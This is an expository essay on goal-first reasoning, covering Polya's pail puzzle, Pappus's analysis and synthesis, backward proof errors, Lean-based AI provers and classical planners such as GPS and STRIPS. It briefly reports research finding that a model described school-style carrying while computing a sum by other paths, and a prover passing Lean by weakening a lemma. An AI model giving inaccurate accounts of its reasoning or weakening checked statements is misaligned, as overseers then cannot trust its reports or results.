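# Working backward from the goal in proofs, plans and language models

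## What it means to work backward

Working backward, also called goal-first reasoning, is a way of solving problems. The solver starts from the result they want, asks what would produce it, then what would produce that, and continues until they reach something they already know or have. Forward reasoning starts from the given facts and derives what follows from them. Mathematicians work backward to find proofs, and people and planning programs do it to find sequences of actions. Researchers have also begun to look inside language models for signs of something similar.

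In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Polya explains working backward with a puzzle. Someone stands at a river with a four-quart pail and a nine-quart pail, both unmarked. How can they bring back exactly six quarts of water?

Polya observes that most people begin with the empty pails and try things. They fill the large pail, pour what they can into the small one, and have five quarts left. That isn't the amount they need, so they empty both pails and try something else. This is forward reasoning, and it may succeed by accident after enough attempts.

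The solver starts from the end, with six quarts in the nine-quart pail, since the four-quart pail is too small to hold them. Just before that, the large pail may have been full, and somebody poured off exactly three quarts. Neither pail measures three quarts, but a four-quart pail that already holds one quart has room for exactly three more. So the solver can look for a way to get one quart into the small pail. Taking four quarts from nine twice leaves one.

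Polya admits that the step to the single quart is hard, and that few people take it without hesitating. The last step is also much easier for someone who has already experimented with the pails and seen one quart left over. So even in this showcase example, the backward search depends partly on earlier forward work. The solver learned which amount to look for by working from the goal, after finding out which amounts were possible by pouring aimlessly.

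The solver found the steps in the order six, three, one, nine minus four minus four. Nobody can pour water in that order. At the river the moves go like this:

| Move | Large pail (9) | Small pail (4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fill the large pail | 9 | 0 |
| 2. Fill the small pail from the large | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Empty the small pail into the river | 5 | 0 |
| 4. Fill the small pail from the large again | 1 | 4 |
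| 5. Empty the small pail into the river | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Pour the one quart into the small pail | 0 | 1 |
| 7. Fill the large pail | 9 | 1 |
| 8. Top up the small pail from the large | 6 | 4 |

*Pouring water into cups* (2020), a programmer's essay on the same puzzle, points out another way to begin. Six is also two plus four, so pouring a full small pail into a large pail that already holds two quarts would produce six. The essay doesn't explore this option, but it works. The solver keeps filling the small pail and pouring it into the large one. Whenever the large pail fills up, the solver empties it into the river and pours in whatever is left in the small pail. The large pail then holds four quarts, eight, three, seven, two and finally six. This takes sixteen moves instead of eight. Asking what would produce a result can turn up several candidates, and some take much more work than others.

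### Discovery order and justification order

The given facts of the puzzle are the two pails' capacities and an unlimited supply of water. The goal is six quarts in the large pail. The steps connecting the facts to the goal can be put in two orders. The discovery order is the order in which the solver found them. In the justification order, each step rests only on the given facts and the steps before it. For the pails, the two orders are roughly the reverse of each other, which is typical of working backward, though real discovery is usually messier.

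The philosopher Hans Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, made the same distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification. He illustrated it with the difference between how a thinker finds a theorem and how the thinker presents it to the public. He described actual thinking as vague and fluctuating, and said it skips whole groups of steps. A published proof comes close to what he called a rational reconstruction, a logically complete substitute for the thinking that took place. Such a reconstruction doesn't have to match how anyone actually thought.

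The idea is much older than Reichenbach's terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analysis*, the Port-Royal Logic, a textbook first published in 1662, separated a method for discovering the truth, called analysis, from a method for making others understand it afterwards, called synthesis. Both names came from Greek geometry.

For the pail puzzle, a reader needs only the justification order. Anyone can check the table by carrying out its eight moves, and whether they work doesn't depend on how Polya found them.

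### Sufficient conditions and consequences

Someone who starts from a goal can ask two questions that are easy to confuse. The answer to "What would guarantee this?" is a sufficient condition, a statement whose truth would make the goal true. The answer to "What would follow from this?" is a consequence. If the goal is six quarts in the large pail, a full large pail beside a small pail holding one quart is a sufficient condition, in the sense that one more pouring reaches the goal. A consequence of the large pail holding six quarts is that it has room for three more.

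Following a single consequence of the goal can be enough to show that the goal is impossible. Suppose the pails hold four and eight quarts, and the goal is to measure five. Every amount you can measure with them comes from adding and subtracting fours and eights, so it must be even. If you could measure five quarts, five would be even. It isn't, so the task is impossible.

A goal of six quarts passes the test, because six is even. But six quarts is also impossible, because sums and differences of fours and eights are always multiples of four. The false assumption that six quarts is possible leads to the true conclusion that six is even, so passing the test doesn't prove that an amount is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Conceptions of Analysis* states the general rule that one statement can follow from another without the reverse being true.

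A false consequence refutes the goal, but a true one does not establish it. A sufficient condition establishes the goal if it is true and leaves the question open if it is false or unobtainable. For example, a third pail holding exactly three quarts would have made Polya's puzzle easy, but the puzzle has a solution even though there is no such pail.

Someone who derives consequences from the goal can still end up with a proof, but only if every step is reversible, meaning that each statement implies the other. Looking for sufficient conditions doesn't require reversible steps, because each condition already guarantees the one found before it, back to the goal. The chain still has to end in something true or something the person can do.

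### Analysis and synthesis

The classic description of the method comes from Book VII of the *Mathematical Collection* by Pappus of Alexandria, one of the last important Greek geometers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main article dates the work to around 300 AD, which is probably a little early. MacTutor's *Pappus of Alexandria*, an online biography, uses firmer evidence, Pappus's observation of a solar eclipse on 18 October 320. It dates the *Collection* to about 340 but notes that some historians think he had finished it by 325. The method was already old by then, and Pappus credited its literature to Euclid, Apollonius and Aristaeus, who had lived centuries earlier.

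Pappus divides the work into analysis and synthesis. In analysis, the geometer assumes the thing sought is already done, asks what it results from, then asks what that results from, and continues until reaching something that is already known or counts as a first principle. In synthesis, the geometer starts from that last thing and derives the others in the opposite order, ending with the thing sought. In the translation in MacTutor's *Pappus on analysis and synthesis in geometry*, Pappus calls analysis "solution backwards". In the pail example, the analysis is the reasoning from six quarts to one, and the synthesis is the table.

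Pappus also separates two uses of the method: theoretical analysis, which seeks to learn whether a claim is true, and problematical analysis, which seeks to find or construct something. Polya renames these "problems to prove" and "problems to find", and the pails puzzle is one of the second kind. Pappus writes that in both kinds, if the analysis arrives at something false or impossible, the thing sought is false or impossible too. That rule holds when the analysis draws consequences from the thing sought, but not when it looks for conditions sufficient for it. Yet Pappus also says to ask what the thing sought results from, which sounds like a search for sufficient conditions, and scholars still dispute how to read him.

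Polya asks whether it is self-deception to assume that the problem is already solved, and answers that the assumption is provisional and does no harm. If nothing satisfies the condition, he argues, an analysis that leads anywhere will lead to a final problem with no solution, which will reveal the impossibility. The assumption also helps, because it is hard to examine how an unknown thing must relate to the given ones without picturing it as existing.

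The finished synthesis must not rely on the assumption, or the argument would be circular. This is simple to check in the table. No line assumes that the pail holds six quarts, and the pail reaches six quarts at move eight through moves that anyone can make.

Working backward also applies outside geometry. Polya imagines a man who wants to cross a swollen creek. The man remembers once crossing a creek on a fallen tree, finds no fallen tree, and begins to wonder how he might bring down a standing one. Here the analysis consists of thoughts and the synthesis of acts. The analysis starts from walking across the creek, which is the last step of the synthesis. Aristotle had already likened deliberation to geometrical analysis in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, since a person who deliberates works back from what they want to something they know how to do.

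### What happens inside a language model

People who solve a problem by working backward can usually say that they did. It is harder to tell whether a language model has worked backward, because the order of the words it writes reveals little about how it computed them.

A language model is a program that continues a text. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and produces a new token. That token joins the text, and the model runs again on the longer text to produce the next. Between input and output, the model computes long lists of numbers, layer by layer, usually called activations (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Some components process the information at a single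 token position, and others move information between positions.

Many models also write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before the final answer. The model processes these steps as input, like any other text, so they can affect the answer. A model can also work through intermediate steps without writing them down, in the activations that lead to a single token.

A language model writes words in order, but its activations at the fourth word can carry information about the fifth, or about the word on which the sentence will end. Later positions can draw on that information, so a word that the model has not yet written can influence the words leading up to it. Training a model to predict the next token does not prevent this and may well encourage it, since the right next word often depends on what comes later in the sentence. *What's the plan?* (2026), a paper on rhymed poetry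 and question answering, accordingly treats planning for a goal token as a process with a forward and a backward stage. Lindsey and colleagues report a case in which a model writing verse represented a rhyme word before it began the line.

The opposite mismatch can also occur, when a model gives an orderly forward explanation of a computation that went differently. Lindsey and colleagues had the model add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Asked how, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Their analysis of the activations found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, suggests that this happens because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people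 have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the example calls for some caution. Still, it shows the difference between justifying an answer and reporting how it was reached, which are easy to confuse. The school method is a good justification of 95 that anyone can check, but it is not how the model reached 95.

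### When the route matters

With a sum, as with the pails, a wrong report of how the steps were chosen does the reader little harm, because the steps guarantee the result no matter who chose them or why. Much reasoning offers no such guarantee. Suppose a surveyor valuing a house already knows the price that buyer and seller have agreed, and looks for recent sales nearby that average out to it. Every sale in the report is real and the arithmetic is correct. The lender who reads it will assume that the surveyor chose the sales first and then calculated the figure from them. If the surveyor chose them because they gave that figure, they are much weaker evidence of what the house is worth, and the lender can't tell this from the report.

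The surveyor and the person at the river both started from the answer. A stranger can verify what one of them produced without knowing where it came from, but the value of what the other produced depends on its origin. A chain of thought may be of either kind, and the reader often cannot tell which. We therefore need to know when starting from the answer is sound and what a written record must say about it.

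## Working backward to a proof

Mathematicians can fairly easily tell when starting from the answer is sound, because they can check the finished proof on its own. The solver writes down exactly what they want to prove and works back through sufficient conditions until they reach something known. Then they write the argument from the known statement to the goal and check every step in that direction.

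Even writing down the goal can be hard. Selden and Selden's *Unpacking the Logic of Mathematical Statements* examines how well undergraduates could translate informal mathematical statements into formal logic, which makes every "for all" and "if" explicit. With simplified statements from calculus, only 8.5 percent of the attempts succeeded. The data come from 61 students in an introductory course on proofs between 1989 and 1993, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. But a student who can't tell whether a statement is about every number or only some number can't know what would be enough to prove it.

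### An inequality, backward and forward

An example is the claim that (a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab) for any two non-negative numbers a and b. The left side is their ordinary average, and the right side is their geometric mean. For 2 and 8, the average is 5 and the geometric mean is 4.

The search starts from the claim itself:

| Statement | Why it would be enough |
|---|---|
| (a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab) | This is the goal. |
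| a + b ≥ 2√(ab) | Halving both sides gives the goal. |
| a − 2√(ab) + b ≥ 0 | Adding 2√(ab) to both sides gives the line above. |
| (√a − √b)² ≥ 0 | Multiplying out the square gives the line above. |

The square of a real number is never negative, so the last line is true and the search can stop. To reach that line, the solver has to notice that a − 2√(ab) + b has the form x² − 2xy + y², which takes some experience.

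The proof reverses these steps. Let a and b be non-negative, so that √a and √b are real numbers. Then (√a − √b)² ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives a − 2√(ab) + b ≥ 0. Adding 2√(ab) to both sides gives a + b ≥ 2√(ab), and halving gives the claim, (a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab). Starting with (√a − √b)² may seem arbitrary, but each line follows from the ones before it.

All of these steps happen to be reversible, so the solver also learns that the two means are equal exactly when (√a − √b)² is zero, that is, when a = b.

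Some backward searches reach a statement that would prove the goal if it were true, but is false. For example, if a and b were both at least √(ab), their average would be too. This inference is valid, but the condition fails for 2 and 8, because √(2 · 8) = 4 and 2 is less than 4, so the solver needs to look for another condition.

Other backward searches drop a condition that the proof needs. Someone might square both sides of the goal to remove the square root, getting (a + b)²/4 ≥ ab, and rearrange this into (a − b)² ≥ 0, which is true for all real numbers. But the original inequality is false when a and b are both −1, because their average is −1 and √(ab) is 1. The problem shows up when we work forward. From (a − b)² ≥ 0 we get (a + b)² ≥ 4ab, and taking square roots (when ab isn't negative) gives |a + b| ≥ 2√(ab). To remove the absolute value signs, we need a + b to be non-negative. The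 claim's condition guarantees this, so the proof works once we state the condition at that step.

### Taking a consequence for a proof

The more serious mistake is to derive consequences from the goal, reach a true statement and stop there. For example, suppose x satisfies √(x + 3) = x − 3. Squaring both sides gives x + 3 = x² − 6x + 9, which rearranges to x² − 7x + 6 = 0, or (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0. So x is 1 or 6. Putting 6 into the original equation gives 3 on both sides, but putting in 1 gives 2 on the left and −2 on the right, so only 6 is a solution.

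The algebra contains no error. It proves that any solution must be 1 or 6, so only two numbers need testing, but it doesn't prove that either is a solution. Squaring can't be reversed here, because 2 and −2 have the same square. The number 1 solves −√(x + 3) = x − 3, which becomes the same equation after squaring. Instead of testing the candidates at the end, the solver could note before squaring that x must be at least 3, because a square root is never negative. With that condition, every step is reversible and 1 is ruled out.

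People who solve equations learn to check their answers by substituting them back in. A proof of a general statement offers no such easy test, so a mistake that substitution would catch can go unnoticed. Course notes from Old Dominion University discuss a proof that starts by asserting the equation it is meant to establish and works down to 1 = 1, then use the same technique to "prove" that 2 = 1. If 2 = 1, then 1 = 2. Adding the two equations gives 3 = 3, and subtracting 2 from each side gives the true statement 1 = 1.

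Here the addition is the irreversible step, since nobody can get from 3 = 3 back to 2 = 1. The last step of the first proof subtracts k + 1 from both sides, which can be reversed. Reversing the steps may therefore rescue a proof like the first, but no rearrangement will rescue the second, even though the two look equally good as written. The notes recommend starting from one side of the equation and transforming it, one equality at a time, into the other.

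UT Austin's *dont do proofs backwards* gives an example from logic in which the steps lead from the conclusion to one of the premises. If the steps are reversed, the first one is invalid, because A doesn't follow from "if A then B" and B.

This mistake is easy to confuse with proof by contradiction, a valid method in which the mathematician assumes that the goal is false and derives something impossible.

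A circular proof uses the goal as a step in proving it. Notes from McGill University list this as a common mistake, but they give one possible reason to assume the goal, which is to look for an equivalent statement that is easier to prove.

### What the Greek geometers were doing

Scholars disagree about Pappus because he seems to describe both searching for premises and drawing consequences. He tells the geometer to ask what the thing sought results from, but also to suppose that it is true and go through whatever is *akolouthon* to it (scholars translate this Greek word in different ways). He says the thing sought is true if this leads to something true, and false if it leads to something false.

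A single chain can satisfy both of those rules only if every step is reversible.

The historian Thomas Heath translated the disputed word as "consequences". Negrepontis and Lamprinidis survey the debate in *The Platonic Anthyphairetic Interpretation of Pappus' Account of Analysis and Synthesis* and report that many scholars took analysis to be a chain of deductions from the goal, with every step reversible. This reading makes both of Pappus's rules correct. It also gives synthesis a purpose because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writing the proof forward shows that the steps reverse. But the reading doesn't fit the passage about asking what the goal results from. Mahoney, who supported the reading, declared in 1968 that a later editor had inserted that passage, which Negrepontis and Lamprinidis call arbitrary.

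Cornford argued in 1932 that the geometers were looking for premises. His reading fits the passage that troubled Mahoney and evidence Gulley gathered in 1958 that writers before and after Pappus mostly thought of analysis as a movement up towards premises. But it is hard to reconcile with the rule about false results, because a false premise doesn't refute the goal, as the failed attempt with 2 and 8 showed.

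Gulley concluded that Pappus had merged accounts of two different methods. Knorr held a similar view and added that the reversible version reflects what mathematicians did, while the premise-seeking version came from philosophers. This interpretation accounts for every sentence in the text, but it implies that Pappus was confused about his own subject. Negrepontis and Lamprinidis reject that implication. They propose instead that each step of analysis corresponds to a step in Plato's method of dividing a kind into narrower kinds. This is a separate theory, and it depends on a particular reading of Plato.

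The philosophers Hintikka and Remes (1974), in *Analysis as Analysis of Figures*, thought the argument about direction was a distraction. In their view, the geometers were analysing figures, and treating analysis as breaking a deduction into steps misplaces the emphasis. They also read the disputed word more loosely, as "concomitants", or things that go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Pappus seems to use a different word for consequences.

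A geometric proof of the earlier inequality shows what they meant. Put two segments of lengths a and b end to end, and draw a semicircle with the whole line as its diameter. The radius is (a + b)/2. From the point where the segments meet, draw a line perpendicular to the diameter until it reaches the semicircle. Similar triangles show that its length is √(ab). No such perpendicular is longer than the radius, so √(ab) can't exceed (a + b)/2.

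The proof is fairly routine once the semicircle is drawn, but the claim is only about two lengths and their means, so asking "what would suffice?" gives no reason to draw one. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the role of such figures and added lines the most important feature of Greek analysis, though it suggests that Hintikka and Remes may have overcompensated by giving direction so little importance.

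The two-methods reading fits Pappus's wording best, but Hintikka and Remes explain where the useful steps come from, which the other readings don't. Both could be right, since the two-methods reading is about what Pappus wrote and Hintikka and Remes's is about what geometers did.

### Goals and subgoals in Lean

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean, which many mathematicians and AI researchers use, ensures that each step runs in the right direction, while the user supplies the ideas.

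Someone proving a theorem in Lean usually gives it a series of instructions called tactics. A tactic acts on the current goal and replaces it with subgoals that would be enough to prove it, or with nothing if it finishes the job. Davis (2025), in *Gödel's Poetry*, gives a small example. The goal is a statement P about a number n. The user writes down two lemmas, or intermediate results: that Q holds for n, and that if Q holds for n, then so does P. Two tactics then finish the argument:

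| Tactic | What remains to prove |
|---|---|
| (start) | P holds for n |
| apply the second lemma | Q holds for n |
| give the first lemma as the exact answer | nothing |

Neither lemma has a proof yet. The user has written "sorry" in place of each proof, a placeholder that Lean accepts. Lean has confirmed that the lemmas together imply the theorem, but one of the lemmas may still be false.

This arrangement prevents the mistake with the square root. Suppose a user wants to prove √(x + 3) = x − 3 for a particular x and would rather prove x + 3 = (x − 3)². Lean allows the replacement only if a theorem shows that the squared equation implies the original. Such a theorem requires x − 3 to be non-negative, so applying it adds that condition as another subgoal. The subgoal is easy to prove when x is 6, but when x is 1 it becomes −2 ≥ 0, which is false, so the attempt fails.

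As the tactics run, Lean builds a formal object that represents the whole proof, and the kernel, a small trusted part of the program, checks it. A file containing the placeholder "sorry" can pass through Lean without an error, so projects test for completeness separately. *Paper2Lean* (2026), which describes a system for formalising research papers, counts a result as proved only when no placeholder, added axiom or error remains. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes a check of the axioms on which a proof depends. A proof passes only if Lean reports no axioms beyond its three standard ones, which also rules out "sorry". Without such a rule, a user could add the goal as an axiom and prove it in one line, and the kernel would accept the circular proof.

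Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates mathematical research into Lean, uses a separate judge for that. Such mismatches have been found in PutnamBench, a collection of 672 formalised problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. According to *Aleph prover* (2026), Logical Intelligence's page about its AI prover, the prover found 28 problems whose formal statement didn't match the English one. The benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28 corrections.

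### Provers that split their own goals

Language models can now supply the lemmas as well. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) combines a general language model, a smaller model trained to write Lean proofs, Lean itself and a search engine for known theorems.

Hilbert first has the specialised model try to prove the theorem four times. If every attempt fails, the general model searches for relevant theorems, writes a proof in ordinary language and turns it into a Lean sketch whose intermediate claims all end in "sorry". Lean checks that these claims would be enough to prove the theorem. The specialised model then tries to prove each claim. If it fails, the general model judges whether the claim is true and properly stated and, if so, tries to write a short proof. If that also fails, the claim gets its own sketch, and the process can repeat up to five levels deep.

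Since Lean checks the sketch before anyone proves its parts, proving all the parts completes the proof. Someone who proved the lemmas first could prove a dozen of them and then find that they don't imply the theorem.

With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the general model, Hilbert solved 99.2 percent of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a collection of high-school competition problems. On PutnamBench, which then had 660 problems, it solved 462, or 70 percent. On its own, the specialised model had solved 86 of 644 problems, using feedback from Lean.

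On miniF2F, the specialised model alone solved 75 percent of the problems in four attempts, while Hilbert reached 98.36 percent with two levels of splitting goals into subgoals. This comparison overstates the benefit of splitting, because Hilbert also had help from a stronger model and used far more computation. Varambally and colleagues therefore tested a version in which only the specialised model was used to prove the subgoals. Its score also rose with each level of splitting, though more slowly, which is better evidence that splitting helps.

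The quality of the proposed subgoals matters a great deal, and a weaker model can follow the same procedure with little benefit. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini with the open model gpt-oss-120b, Hilbert solved only 88 PutnamBench problems, about the same share as the specialised model solved without splitting problems into subgoals.

#### When a subgoal fails

Hilbert's successors in 2026 differ mainly in how they handle a subgoal they can't prove. In *Goedel-Architect*, Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) object that a system that splits goals recursively can keep working on a strategy that won't lead to a proof. Their system lays out all the lemmas in one graph, tries to prove them in parallel, and then revises the whole graph based on the failures.

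It also tries to prove that a suspicious lemma is false. In one problem, the system had proposed that every non-decreasing, completely multiplicative function f from natural numbers to integers is a power function. (Completely multiplicative means that f(ab) = f(a)f(b) for all a and b.) The zero function meets these conditions but isn't a power function, because a power function equals 1 at 1. The system proved the lemma false, added the condition f(1) = 1, and rebuilt the plan around the corrected lemma. It disproved at least one of its lemmas in 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems. False lemmas are evidently a normal part of the search, and a counterexample often shows which condition is missing.

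Goedel-Architect solved 75.6 percent of PutnamBench from the formal statements alone, and 88.8 percent with more attempts and proofs in ordinary language to guide its first plan. Chung and colleagues looked more closely at nine problems from several competitions. The system failed on all nine without an informal proof, in 4 to 12 runs each, but solved them all when given informal proofs from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the improvement may reflect the help of another capable model. Still, the system could already check and revise a plan, but it lacked a good idea of which lemmas to aim for.

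*MechMath* (Qiu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a complete but faulty Lean proof. It replaces the innermost failing part with "sorry", runs Lean again and repeats this until the rest passes. Only the missing parts become subgoals, so the system keeps whatever was already right. If a subgoal leads to an identical subgoal, the system detects the loop and goes back to trying a direct proof. MechMath solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam.

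*MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) reports proofs of all 12 of those problems and of 10 of 23 harder theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. The plan for one theorem, due to Burnside, grew from 6 statements to 32. Lean accepted one lemma in it only because the system had weakened the statement, and a separate check caught the change. Another lemma was false because it lacked a necessary condition. A trial run on a different theorem took 17 hours, and its plan grew to 58 statements, perhaps because the system had chosen an approach for which Lean's library offered little support.

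*FormaTheoria* (2026) applies a similar division of labour to whole theories, with the classification of finite simple groups as its long-term target. One agent tries to prove a statement, and if it reports that the statement is too hard, another adds helper lemmas.

#### Whether splitting is what helps

These systems use different language models, so their scores don't show which design is best. Chung and colleagues reran Hilbert's procedure with the model they had used for their own system. On miniF2F, Hilbert solved 83.6 percent of the problems and Goedel-Architect solved 99.2 percent. A single agent on the same model, with access to Lean and a theorem search but no prescribed splitting, reached 97.1 percent in 32 attempts, so elaborate splitting may be unnecessary for problems of that difficulty. On a sample of 200 PutnamBench problems, the single agent solved 54.5 percent and Goedel-Architect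 solved 76 percent, so planning the lemmas seems to help on harder problems.

Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) argue for a simple design in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*. Their agent writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages, keeps notes and tries again. It solved 54.7 percent of PutnamBench without a separate procedure for splitting goals. When they added its components one at a time, repeated repair produced the largest gain. They didn't test recursive splitting as a component, so their results don't show how much it would add.

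Qiu and colleagues compared the two approaches, though on only four problems. With a limit of 128 model calls per problem, starting over after each failure solved none, repeated repair solved three, and cutting out the faulty parts solved all four.

Researchers also train models to split goals themselves. In *daVinci-Prover*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) made theorem decomposition a quarter of a large training collection, alongside examples of proof search, revision and work with Lean. This extra training raised their 9-billion-parameter model's PutnamBench score from 22.3 to 24.9 percent. The gain is modest, and because they added all the kinds of example together, it is unclear how much came from decomposition.

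By August 2026, Logical Intelligence's Aleph had solved all 672 PutnamBench problems, with an average of 18 lemmas and theorems per proof. This result doesn't show whether Aleph worked backward. Requena and colleagues noted in February that the company had published no detailed account of Aleph's design. The finished proofs don't show the order in which Aleph found the steps either, because a Lean file lists each lemma before the results that depend on it, regardless of which came first in the search.

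## Working backward to a plan

Once a mathematician has proved a lemma, it stays true whatever they prove next, but actions change the world, so one step in a plan can undo what an earlier step achieved. If you spend your money on a train ticket, you no longer have the money, and a plan that needs both the ticket and the money at the same time will fail. Anyone working backward to a plan has to keep track of what each action destroys as well as what it achieves.

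AI researchers began turning this kind of reasoning into exact procedures in the 1950s. Means-ends analysis, backward chaining and goal regression all replace a goal with subgoals but find the subgoals in different ways. Only goal regression checks each action against everything the plan still has to achieve.

### Means-ends analysis

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon presented a program called the General Problem Solver, or GPS, at a conference in Paris in June 1959. Their paper appeared the following month in the magazine *Computers and Automation*. They had asked college students to think aloud while solving problems in symbolic logic, and they built GPS to imitate the students' methods as closely as possible.

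Newell, Shaw and Simon introduce means-ends analysis, the program's main method, with an everyday example. A parent wants to take their son to nursery school. The difference between what they have and what they want is distance, and a car reduces distance. The car won't run without a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries. The people at the shop don't know that the parent needs one, but the parent can phone them. The search starts with the goal of getting to the nursery school and ends with a phone call, which the parent can make right away.

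To work like this, GPS needs a way to detect differences between the present situation and the goal, and a ranking of those differences by difficulty. It also needs a table that lists which actions affect which differences. It then repeats four steps:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and pick the most important difference.
2. Look up an action in the table that affects this kind of difference.
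3. If the action doesn't fit the present situation, set up a subgoal of changing the situation until it does.
4. Apply the action and compare the result with the goal again.

In logic, the "situation" is a formula and the "actions" are rules for rewriting it. Newell, Shaw and Simon show GPS turning "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R":

| Present formula | Difference from the goal | Rule applied |
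|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P then Q) | The two halves are in the wrong order | Swap the sides of an "and" |
| (if not P then Q) and R | The left half has "if … then" instead of "or" | Rewrite "if not P then Q" as "P or Q" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the sides of an "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | |

Before GPS found the second rule, it tried one that converts between "or" and "and". That rule needs an "or" to work on, and the formula had "if … then", so GPS would first have had to remove the same difference it was already trying to remove. GPS rejected this subgoal because it was no easier than the original, and moved on to the next rule in the table.

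GPS works on hard differences first, even if that creates easier ones. It treats a missing letter as harder to fix than a wrong order, and it handles differences in the whole formula before differences inside its parts. The same steps work in other subjects if someone supplies a new table. With a table for trigonometry, GPS proved that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, using 33 goals and subgoals.

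Means-ends analysis works backward only in part. GPS chooses an action for its effect and then looks for a way to make the action possible, which is backward reasoning. But as soon as the action is possible, GPS applies it and continues from the new situation, which is forward reasoning. The method also looks only one step ahead, as Newell, Shaw and Simon acknowledged.

To compensate, they added a second method in which GPS drops some details, solves the simplified problem and uses the solution as an outline for the full one. In their example, GPS ignored the order of the letters and the difference between "and", "or" and "if". The first outline failed when GPS put the details back, but the second worked. They also warned that their printed examples concentrate on the correct path and show too little of the trial and error the program needed.

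### Backward chaining

Backward chaining works on a collection of if-then rules and doesn't measure differences at all. Its best-known early use was in MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that diagnosed infectious blood diseases. The University of Texas at Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* sketches the algorithm. MYCIN has a list of possible diseases, and takes each in turn as a goal to establish:

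1. If the goal is among the known facts, it is established.
2. Otherwise, find a rule whose conclusion is the goal, and try to establish each of the rule's conditions in the same way.
3. If no rule has the goal as its conclusion, ask the user.

The sketch leaves out the numbers MYCIN used to express how certain a conclusion was. A full program would also try another rule if the first rule's conditions failed.

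Suppose a gardener's program has two rules. If the soil is wet and the roots are rotting, the plant has had too much water. If the roots smell bad, they are rotting. The program has wet soil stored as a fact, and its goal is to determine whether the plant has had too much water. The first rule gives it two subgoals, wet soil and rotting roots. The stored fact meets the first. No stored fact meets the second, so the program uses the second rule, which makes bad-smelling roots the next subgoal. No rule has that as its conclusion, so the program prompts the gardener for the answer. If the answer is yes, both conditions of the first rule hold, and so does the goal.

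Forward chaining would start from the wet soil and apply every rule whose conditions hold, even if the conclusions were irrelevant to the question. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* notes that the two methods establish the validity of an argument in the same way, but programs that use them behave quite differently. A backward-chaining program asks only questions that bear on its current goal, so it can explain why it is asking them.

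Lean's "apply" tactic performs a single step of backward chaining, with a lemma as the rule. Backward chaining can also be used to make test problems. For example, *ReEfBench* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) generates logic problems for language models by starting from a random conclusion and adding premises backward, which ensures that each conclusion has a proof.

Backward chaining is sound when facts stay true after someone uses them, as they do in mathematics and usually in diagnosis. Smelling a plant's roots, for example, doesn't dry the soil. But suppose a traveller has money, and someone writes the rule "if you have money, you can get a ticket" and asks the program whether the traveller can have both a ticket and money. The program uses the fact that the traveller has money twice, once to establish the ticket and once to establish the money. It answers yes because the rule doesn't represent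 that buying the ticket spends the money.

### Describing what an action changes

One way to fix this is to write logical statements about what is true before and after each action. Cordell Green's earlier system did this, but it also needed statements about everything an action leaves unchanged. When a robot crosses a room, for example, the boxes stay where they were, and Green's system might have to prove this for a box after every move. Researchers call the difficulty of handling these unchanged facts the frame problem.

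Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, proposed a simpler convention for a program that would plan the actions of a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. They described each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, an add list of facts the action makes true, and a delete list of facts that may no longer be true afterwards. The program assumes everything else stays the same.

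STRIPS used means-ends analysis, although people sometimes associate it with goal regression. Fikes and Nilsson later recalled that Fikes had arrived "steeped" in the GPS tradition from Carnegie, where Simon worked. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a search for a sequence of actions that turns the initial model of the world into one where the goal is provably true. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, checks whether a model satisfies the goal. If it doesn't, STRIPS uses the unfinished proof to identify what is missing and looks for an action whose add list would supply it.

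In their 1970 note, written before they had finished the program, Nilsson and Fikes work through an example. A robot is at place a, box B is at b, and box C is at c. The goal is to have B at k and C somewhere other than c. Pushing C away would achieve the second part, and the robot must be at c to do that. So the plan begins with the robot walking from a to c and pushing C to a destination that STRIPS leaves open. The robot must then be at b to push B to k. STRIPS therefore chooses b as the destination for C, because pushing C there also takes the robot to B. The finished plan has only three actions: walk to c, push C to b, and push B to k.

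### Goal regression

Planners that use goal regression kept the STRIPS descriptions but changed the search. They work out what must hold before an action for the goal to hold after it, instead of applying actions to a model of the world. *Goal Regression*, a paper on the logic of this method, argues that people generally make plans this way.

Bonet and Geffner (2001) give the rule for STRIPS-style actions. The goal is a set of facts that must all be true together. An action is usable if it adds at least one fact in the goal and deletes none of them. The planner then computes:

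**new goal = (old goal − facts the action adds) + the action's preconditions**

The planner repeats this step with the new goal until every fact in the goal is true in the starting situation. The plan is the list of actions it chose, in reverse order.

The rule excludes actions that add nothing in the goal, because there would be no point in using them, and actions that delete something in the goal, because the goal would be false straight afterward. The planner can drop the facts that the action adds, since the action will make them true, but the other facts in the goal must already hold. The preconditions must hold too, or nobody could perform the action.

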